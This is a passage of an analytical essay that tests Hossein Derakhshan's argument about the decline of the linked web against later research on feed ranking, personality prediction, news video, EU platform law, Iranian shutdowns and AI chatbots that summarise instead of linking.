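Another difficulty is that writers respond to ranking too. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, asked about 800 Twitter users how individual tweets made them feel. Tweets from the ranked feed gave them a worse opinion of their political opponents than tweets from a chronological feed did. The researchers point out that the Facebook experiment couldn't measure how ranking changes what people write. Someone who got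 a chronological feed in 2020 still saw posts by people who had spent years learning what did well on Facebook. If bloggers had stopped linking because links got no likes, changing one reader's feed wouldn't bring the links back.

For the same reason, a chronological feed is a poor substitute for the web of blogs. It sorts the same posts from the same accounts by time, which favours whoever posts most often. A blog reader in 2008 could follow a link to a writer they had never heard of, then find others through that writer's blogroll. These experiments all compared one feed with another. They qualify Derakhshan's claim about ranking, since ranking changes what people see but doesn't narrow it in every direction. His larger claim, that people met a wider range of ideas when they read blogs, remains untested.

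### What 150 likes can predict

Derakhshan's figures of 150 and 300 likes come from *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell, 2015). In that study, 86,220 volunteers filled in a 100-item personality questionnaire and shared their Facebook likes through an app. The researchers trained software to estimate five traits, including extraversion, from the likes alone. Friends, relatives, colleagues and spouses described some of the volunteers using a ten-item questionnaire.

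The researchers then compared the estimates with the volunteers' own answers. The software's estimates had an average correlation of 0.56 with those answers, and the human ones 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement. The software needed about 10 likes to beat a colleague, 70 to beat a friend or housemate, 150 to beat a family member and 300 to beat a spouse.

Derakhshan repeated the numbers correctly, apart from narrowing "family member" to parents, but he was wrong to say that Facebook could "know us" better than they do. The software estimated five scores, and a correlation of 0.56 means that it accounted for about 31% of the variation in them (0.56 squared). The study measured accuracy against the volunteers' own descriptions of themselves, so a mother who saw her son more clearly than he saw himself would have counted as wrong. The software had also learned from thousands of completed questionnaires,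 while the relatives had no practice. The study avoided some of these problems in another check, which found that the software's scores predicted outcomes such as substance use better than the human judgments did.

Derakhshan's argument from prediction to control is incomplete, because predicting a person's traits doesn't give anyone a way to change what that person does. A company that knows someone is an introvert still needs a message that works better on introverts than one it could have sent to everybody.

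Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Psychological targeting as an effective approach to digital mass persuasion*. They ran three Facebook advertising campaigns that reached more than 3.5 million people, using likes to aim different ads at people who were probably extraverted, introverted, or more or less open to new experiences. Ads that matched the audience's personality got up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases than ads that didn't. Purchases were very rare, however. The first campaign reached about 3.1 million people and led to 390 purchases.

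Even the relative gains are uncertain. *Field studies of psychologically targeted ads face threats to internal validity* (Eckles, Gordon and Johnson, 2018) objects that Facebook shows each ad to the users most likely to respond to it, not to random groups. The people who saw the matching ads may therefore have differed from those who saw the others. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) avoided this problem because the researchers assigned the messages. It found that political messages an AI model tailored to individuals were persuasive, but no more so than the model's untailored messages.

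The experiments on X are better evidence for Derakhshan's fear than the study he cited. They show that whoever ranks the posts in a feed can shift its readers' opinions a little, and the researchers did this without estimating anyone's personality. The evidence supports his claim that likes make people more predictable, but not his inference from predictability to control. Small shifts across millions of users could still matter in a close election.

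### Whether people still read

The Reuters Institute's *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026), an online survey of about 97,500 people in 48 markets, provides the best recent figures on Derakhshan's suspicion that text is disappearing. Each week, 77% of respondents watch news video online, and in 45 of the 48 markets more people watch news online than on broadcast television. The share who watch on publishers' own websites and apps has fallen by ten percentage points since 2021, to 23%, so all the growth has happened on platforms such as YouTube and TikTok. This fits his prediction of a television-internet quite well, and 27% of respondents watch on-demand news through apps on a television set.

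The survey is much less informative about reading. It counts anyone who watched a news video in the past week as a viewer, even someone who saw one clip and read forty articles. It also relies on people's memories, slightly over-represents those who are often online, and covers only news. Since 2020, use of news websites and apps has fallen by 12 percentage points, to 51%, but use of broadcast television news has fallen by 13. Some of both declines may be due to falling interest in news rather than a new preference for video.

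Not all this video is as passive as Derakhshan expected. Reuters Institute's *From broadcast news to streaming and platforms* (2026) reports that 54% of people who get news on TikTok mostly come across it while they are there for something else, much as they might with the television left on, while 55% of those who get news on YouTube go looking for it. Among people who watch news on YouTube, 52% of those aged 18 to 24 watch videos longer than five minutes, compared with 41% of those over 55, which doesn't fit the picture of a young audience that can no longer concentrate.

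The survey can't separate the effects of people's habits from those of the platforms' rules. But after Meta decided to show more news on Facebook, the share of people using the site for news rose again, mostly among those aged 45 and over. The Reuters Institute thinks the decision probably contributed. If so, the platform's choices affect what people consume even when their tastes haven't changed much.

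The evidence supports the claim that people watch more online, but it doesn't test whether they read less. Chatbots complicate that second question because their answers are mostly text, and ten per cent of respondents use them for news each week. Derakhshan treated text and links as parts of the same thing, since the web he missed had plenty of both, but a chatbot can give someone a page of text and little reason to click on anything.

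## How the argument fared in later debates on platform power and AI

Derakhshan soon gave up on saving the web. In his interview with Nachawati Rego, he blamed both social networks and mobile apps for its decline. He wanted content inside apps to have web addresses so that people could link to it. Addresses wouldn't have changed what the networks chose to show, so he also called for more varied feeds. He thought closed networks created ideological bubbles in which groups such as ISIS found recruits, though he gave no evidence for this.

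He also began to see a role for governments. He told Maiello that the Stream could take other forms, and that people should be able to choose, for example, an algorithm that favours news over friends or one that challenges them. Companies would first have to open up their algorithms, which "needs policy and the state". In September 2016 he told DW that individuals could do little except push governments to intervene, and admitted that he didn't know the solution. He had in mind governments that value representative democracy, and didn't discuss what a government like Iran's might do with power over people's feeds.

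### Television or platform design

In a piece from the summer of 2016, available on his website, Derakhshan warned that complex text was becoming the privilege of a small elite, as in the Middle Ages, while everyone else would communicate mainly through images, videos and emojis.

He developed this idea in *Social Media Is Killing Discourse Because It's Too Much Like TV*, published in MIT Technology Review three weeks after Donald Trump won the 2016 US presidential election. The article relies on the media scholar Neil Postman, who argued in *Amusing Ourselves to Death* (1985) that television presents every subject as entertainment and leaves viewers with an illusion of knowledge. Derakhshan thinks social media shares this fault and adds personalisation. A television bulletin is the same for everybody, so viewers sometimes hear things they would rather not. Social media algorithms are designed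 to keep each user on the site, which doesn't require showing them anything unwelcome. He concludes that society has become fragmented and emotional, and that lack of contact with opposing views has radicalised it. But he grants that Trump's rise had deeper causes, such as inequality and a shrinking middle class.

The same day, Fortune (2016) credited Derakhshan with writing "eloquently" about how social networks had come to resemble television, so at least this later article clearly drew on his work.

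Alan Jacobs, a literary scholar, disagreed on a blog at The New Atlantis. He pointed out that much of the damage during the election came through text, and that Trump rarely used images in his tweets. He also thought Instagram, a platform for pictures, had the least abuse and misinformation of any major network. He blamed platforms whose design promotes novelty, instant response and the rapid spread of lies.

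Jacobs gives no figures for his claim about Instagram. The example of Trump's tweets is harder for Derakhshan to answer, because Twitter was one of the platforms he praised for favouring text and links. He could reply that a tweet is too short to count as the writing Postman valued. Postman's definition of disinformation includes "fragmented or superficial" information and doesn't mention pictures, so many tweets would qualify as disinformation. But this reply depends on length and context, which an hour-long filmed lecture can also have.

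This objection doesn't affect most of the 2015 essay. Jacobs's complaint about novelty is very close to what Derakhshan had already written about the Stream, and a feed of text can have as few links as a feed of photographs. His points about centralisation and ownership are also unaffected. The objection does weaken the argument late in the essay, where Derakhshan turns from links to television, the subject he then made the centre of his work.

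Derakhshan's account of why people stay on social media is also doubtful. He reasons that people wouldn't want to spend time where everyone seems mean and disapproving, so algorithms must favour comfort. But Milli and colleagues found that Twitter's ranked feed, which was built to hold people's attention, showed them tweets that lowered their opinion of their political opponents.

The article advises readers to follow people the algorithm doesn't suggest, and to confuse it by liking things they dislike. A year later, Derakhshan and Claire Wardle, a misinformation researcher, wrote *Information Disorder* (2017), a report for the Council of Europe. In an accompanying article on his website, they argue that people like and share news partly to show others who they are. This is a problem for the earlier advice, because someone who follows a page from the other political side may have to explain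 it to friends. The argument also extends Derakhshan's old complaint about likes to false news, since a person may share a story to show loyalty without much caring whether it is true.

### The filter bubble abandoned

By 2021 Derakhshan had dropped one of his main claims, made in 2016, that a lack of contact with different ideas was radicalising people. *Mass personalization of truth*, his Nieman Lab prediction for that year, calls the filter bubble "a now discredited theory". He says the evidence shows that people do meet different ideas online, and that their beliefs have little to do with how much dissent they see. The article doesn't mention his earlier view. The Facebook experiments of 2020 fit his new position fairly well. The later ones on X suggest that he may have moved too far, since changing what people saw there did shift some attitudes.

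Derakhshan's new worry about personalisation came from a memory of prison. In *On the mass personalisation of truth*, he describes hearing a newspaper rustle through a ventilation shaft, five months into solitary confinement. The guards had said that nobody on the ward was allowed newspapers, but he now knew that other prisoners were getting something he was not. He argues that personalised services could leave people with no way to make such a discovery. If every customer gets a different insurance premium and every voter a different message, nobody can tell whether they are being treated fairly. A politician could run as a racist to some voters and an anti-racist to others.

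This argument is better than the one it replaced because it doesn't depend on feeds changing anyone's opinions. It also suggests a practical remedy. EU law already requires the largest platforms to keep public archives of the advertisements they carry, so a journalist can compare what a political party tells different groups. No similar archive shows what each person's feed contained.

### Sanctions and Instagram

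In the essay, Derakhshan feared that American companies might close the accounts of everyone from Iran because of sanctions. In December 2018 Slack, a workplace messaging service, closed accounts that it linked to Iran, including some held by people living in other countries. It later apologised for its mistakes. In July 2019 GitHub, where programmers store and share code, restricted accounts in Iran. It restored full service in January 2021, after obtaining a US government licence.

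These cases partly support his argument. Neither company was a social network, and GitHub left public projects available. But Slack acted without warning, as he had feared, and people with no current connection to Iran lost access to their messages. Programmers usually keep a copy of their code on their own computers, so a GitHub user could lose a project's address and still have the work. Derakhshan had drawn much the same distinction between recovering his Facebook posts and recovering his profile's address.

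Derakhshan was wrong to say in the essay that Iran didn't take Instagram seriously enough to block it. In an article about the protests that began in December 2017, he reported that hardliners had forced President Hassan Rouhani to block Instagram and the messaging service Telegram, which they accused of inciting violence. He now attributed Instagram's earlier availability to Rouhani, who had protected it from the hardliners while giving up on Facebook and Twitter. If so, Instagram was available in 2015 because one faction defended it, not because the government was indifferent to it.

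Instagram, a photo app with hardly any working links, turned out to matter a good deal politically in Iran. The government blocked it again during the Woman, Life, Freedom protests of 2022. New Lines Magazine's *Iran's Internet Blackout Was Decades in the Making* reports that the authorities also cut international access altogether, and that Instagram and WhatsApp remained disrupted after access returned. Habibinia's *Post-war internet in Iran* (2026) reports that users still had great difficulty reaching Instagram in June 2026.

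Earlier in 2026, after war broke out, ordinary Iranians lost internet access for about 88 days. Tufekci had argued that a big platform is harder to ban than a single blog, but during such a shutdown, readers inside the country can reach neither.

### What the remedies would fix

Some of what Derakhshan wanted from governments is now law in the European Union. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to offer at least one feed that isn't based on profiling, the use of personal data to predict what someone will like. The Digital Markets Act requires the biggest technology companies to let people transfer their data to other services.

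If Derakhshan posted his 2014 link again, Facebook friends who had switched to a feed without profiling would see it if that feed showed the newest posts first and they looked soon enough. But a feed that showed everybody the most popular posts would also satisfy the rule against profiling, and a bare link with three likes would rank at the bottom of it. Friends who kept the default feed would notice no difference. Data portability would help with another of his complaints by letting him take his posts with him, but he would still lose his readers, and links from other people's pages would still point to the old addresses.

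Enforcement is another difficulty. DSA Observatory's *Reclaiming the Algorithm* (2026) predicts cautious regulators, conservative courts and evasion by the platforms. It recommends opening the platforms to feeds run by independent companies. People vs Big Tech, a campaign coalition, describes how this would work. Instagram would ask people creating a profile whether they want it or another provider to choose what they see, and they could use Instagram's other features either way.

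Derakhshan makes a similar proposal, which he calls platform neutrality. He wants to separate a platform's core code, its algorithms and its users' data, much as personal computing separated hardware, operating systems and software. One company might sell a plug-in for Google Maps that suggests safer routes at night, and another might offer a Facebook feed that parents can adjust for their children. He had asked for customisable algorithms in 2016. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama and a Stanford working group proposed independent feed providers, which they called "middleware", in 2020, but there is no sign that they got the idea from him.

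Derakhshan expects competition between algorithms to solve problems of monopoly, transparency, accountability and privacy. The privacy claim is the least convincing, because more companies would handle people's data, including posts by friends who never agreed to it. But he also told Nieman Storyboard that people prefer video because they are overworked and would rather be entertained than intellectually provoked. If he is right, many of them will choose an entertaining algorithm when they can, and writers will still have to compete on its terms.

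Open social protocols go further, because they let separate services exchange posts and followers. Mastodon uses ActivityPub, and its users can move to another server and keep their followers, although their old posts stay behind. Bluesky uses the AT Protocol, which lets people use a domain they own as their name and choose feeds that others have built. This comes closest to what Derakhshan had in 2007, when he pointed hoder.com at a new host and his readers could still find him. Open protocols can't make people click on links, though, and a government can still block the servers.

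### When software writes the answer

These remedies all assume that a platform shows people things other people have written, but AI chatbots write the text themselves. If a reader asks a chatbot whether the Persian novel in the earlier example is any good, the system may search the web, find the review and the two others it links to, and write a paragraph saying that critics admire the prose but dislike the ending. It may list its sources underneath.

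A ranked feed might have hidden Derakhshan's review, but anyone who found it there would have seen his name and a way to reach his own words. The AI answer combines his opinion with two others and rewords it, so if he loved the ending and the other reviewers hated it, the disagreement may disappear. The answer can also misstate his opinion, which a feed can't do just by reordering posts. Unless the reader clicks, Derakhshan won't know that anyone used his review, whereas in 2014 he could at least see his three likes.

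Derakhshan's comparison with television fits chatbots less well, since a person who asks a chatbot a question chooses the subject and mostly gets text back. His later argument about fairness may fit better. Two people can argue about a review because both can open it, but a chatbot may give each of them a different paragraph that nobody else sees. He made that argument about feeds, advertising and insurance, so its extension to chatbots shouldn't be credited to him.

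In an undated post, Derakhshan himself predicts that there will be thousands or even millions of AI models, as morally mixed as human beings, and that societies will have to manage them through education, law enforcement and correction. The post doesn't mention search engines or links. He now studies the social effects of AI-driven, personalised media at King's College London, according to Al Jazeera's *Hossein Derakhshan*.

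In Aeon's *When AI summaries replace hyperlinks, thought itself is flattened*, the literary scholar Collin Jennings writes that early plans for the web presented links as a way to record how a person's mind moves from one idea to another. A link therefore preserves someone's judgement that two things belong together. Derakhshan had made a related point in 2017, that a person picks the page a link leads to, while a hashtag only puts a post in a category. An AI answer may contain many connections between ideas, but readers usually can't tell who first made them.

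Mojeek's *Generative AI Threatens Diversity and Hyperlinks* (2023) resembles Derakhshan's essay even more closely. It argues that social networks began to suffocate the web of links and that AI answers are continuing the process. But it names neither him nor his essay, so the resemblance isn't evidence of influence. Mojeek, itself a search engine, asked several services for great places to visit in Rome. It reports that its own results were all ordinary links, while Google's chatbot Bard gave none and Microsoft's Bing Chat gave two. The test compared early chatbots on a single question, chosen by a company with a competing product to sell.

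Kent Walker, a senior Google executive, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that he didn't believe the company had plans "to get rid of links altogether", according to openparliament.ca. But linked sites can still lose visitors, because people click on links less often when a summary appears above them.

### Whether the sources can survive

In *AI and the Collapse of the www*, the economist Chan (2026) models what could happen to those sites. Visits fund content and help search engines judge which sources are good. An AI company that gives too little weight to the future supply of content will send too few people to its sources. Some costly information then becomes "subcritical", which roughly means that it no longer brings in enough to replace itself.

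Suppose, with invented numbers, that a review costs $500 to produce and earns two cents a visit. With 30,000 visits it earns $600. If AI answers take away a third of the visits, it earns $400, or 80% of the cost of the next review. Ten reviews then fund eight more, those eight fund about six, and so on. In Chan's model this decline can happen even if every answer is accurate and every user is rational. It can also reinforce itself, because ordinary search gets worse as it loses information about which sources people value, and this pushes more people towards AI.

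A model of how a collapse might happen doesn't show that one is under way. Padilla and colleagues found that new chatbot users made far fewer page requests to the smallest sites, which is at least consistent with a collapse. Chan proposes royalties to compensate for lost visitors, along with audited records of where answers come from. Royalties could keep a newspaper going, but they would do less for someone like Derakhshan in 2008, who valued readers largely because he could send them on to other bloggers.

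Anil Dash, a technologist and longtime blogger, thinks the danger is immediate. In *Endgame for the Open Web* (2026), he argues that search engines had an understanding with publishers that they would copy pages and send readers in return, but that AI companies copy the pages and send almost nobody. Dash says some technology publishers have lost more than 90% of their traffic, and that AI companies ignore robots.txt, a file that lists which pages a site doesn't want automated visitors to access.

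Dash believes 2026 will determine whether the open web survives, but his list of threats makes this hard to establish because it is so varied and some of them have little to do with AI answers. For example, Spotify and Netflix are pressing podcasters to use closed formats, which does not depend on chatbots.

Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the web, doesn't think AI has to destroy it. He has long wanted software to read the web on people's behalf. In 2001 he and two co-authors proposed a "Semantic Web", in which software agents would use data on web pages for tasks such as arranging medical appointments. Given that history, it is hard to treat machine reading as an attack on the web in itself, though the problem of who pays for the pages remains. Dash mentions the technology writer Mike Masnick's argument that AI might help revive the open web. He doubts that the big companies' systems could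 do this but thinks web communities might build better ones.

Publishers can try to block AI crawlers, the programs that copy their pages, or put their work behind passwords and paywalls. This may protect their income, but it also closes part of the open web. Dash, who sympathises with publishers, warns that researchers lose access as well, and that machine-written junk will make up more of what remains free to read. Small search engines such as Mojeek also need to crawl pages. Some publishers have already blocked the Internet Archive, which preserved nearly all of Derakhshan's old posts.
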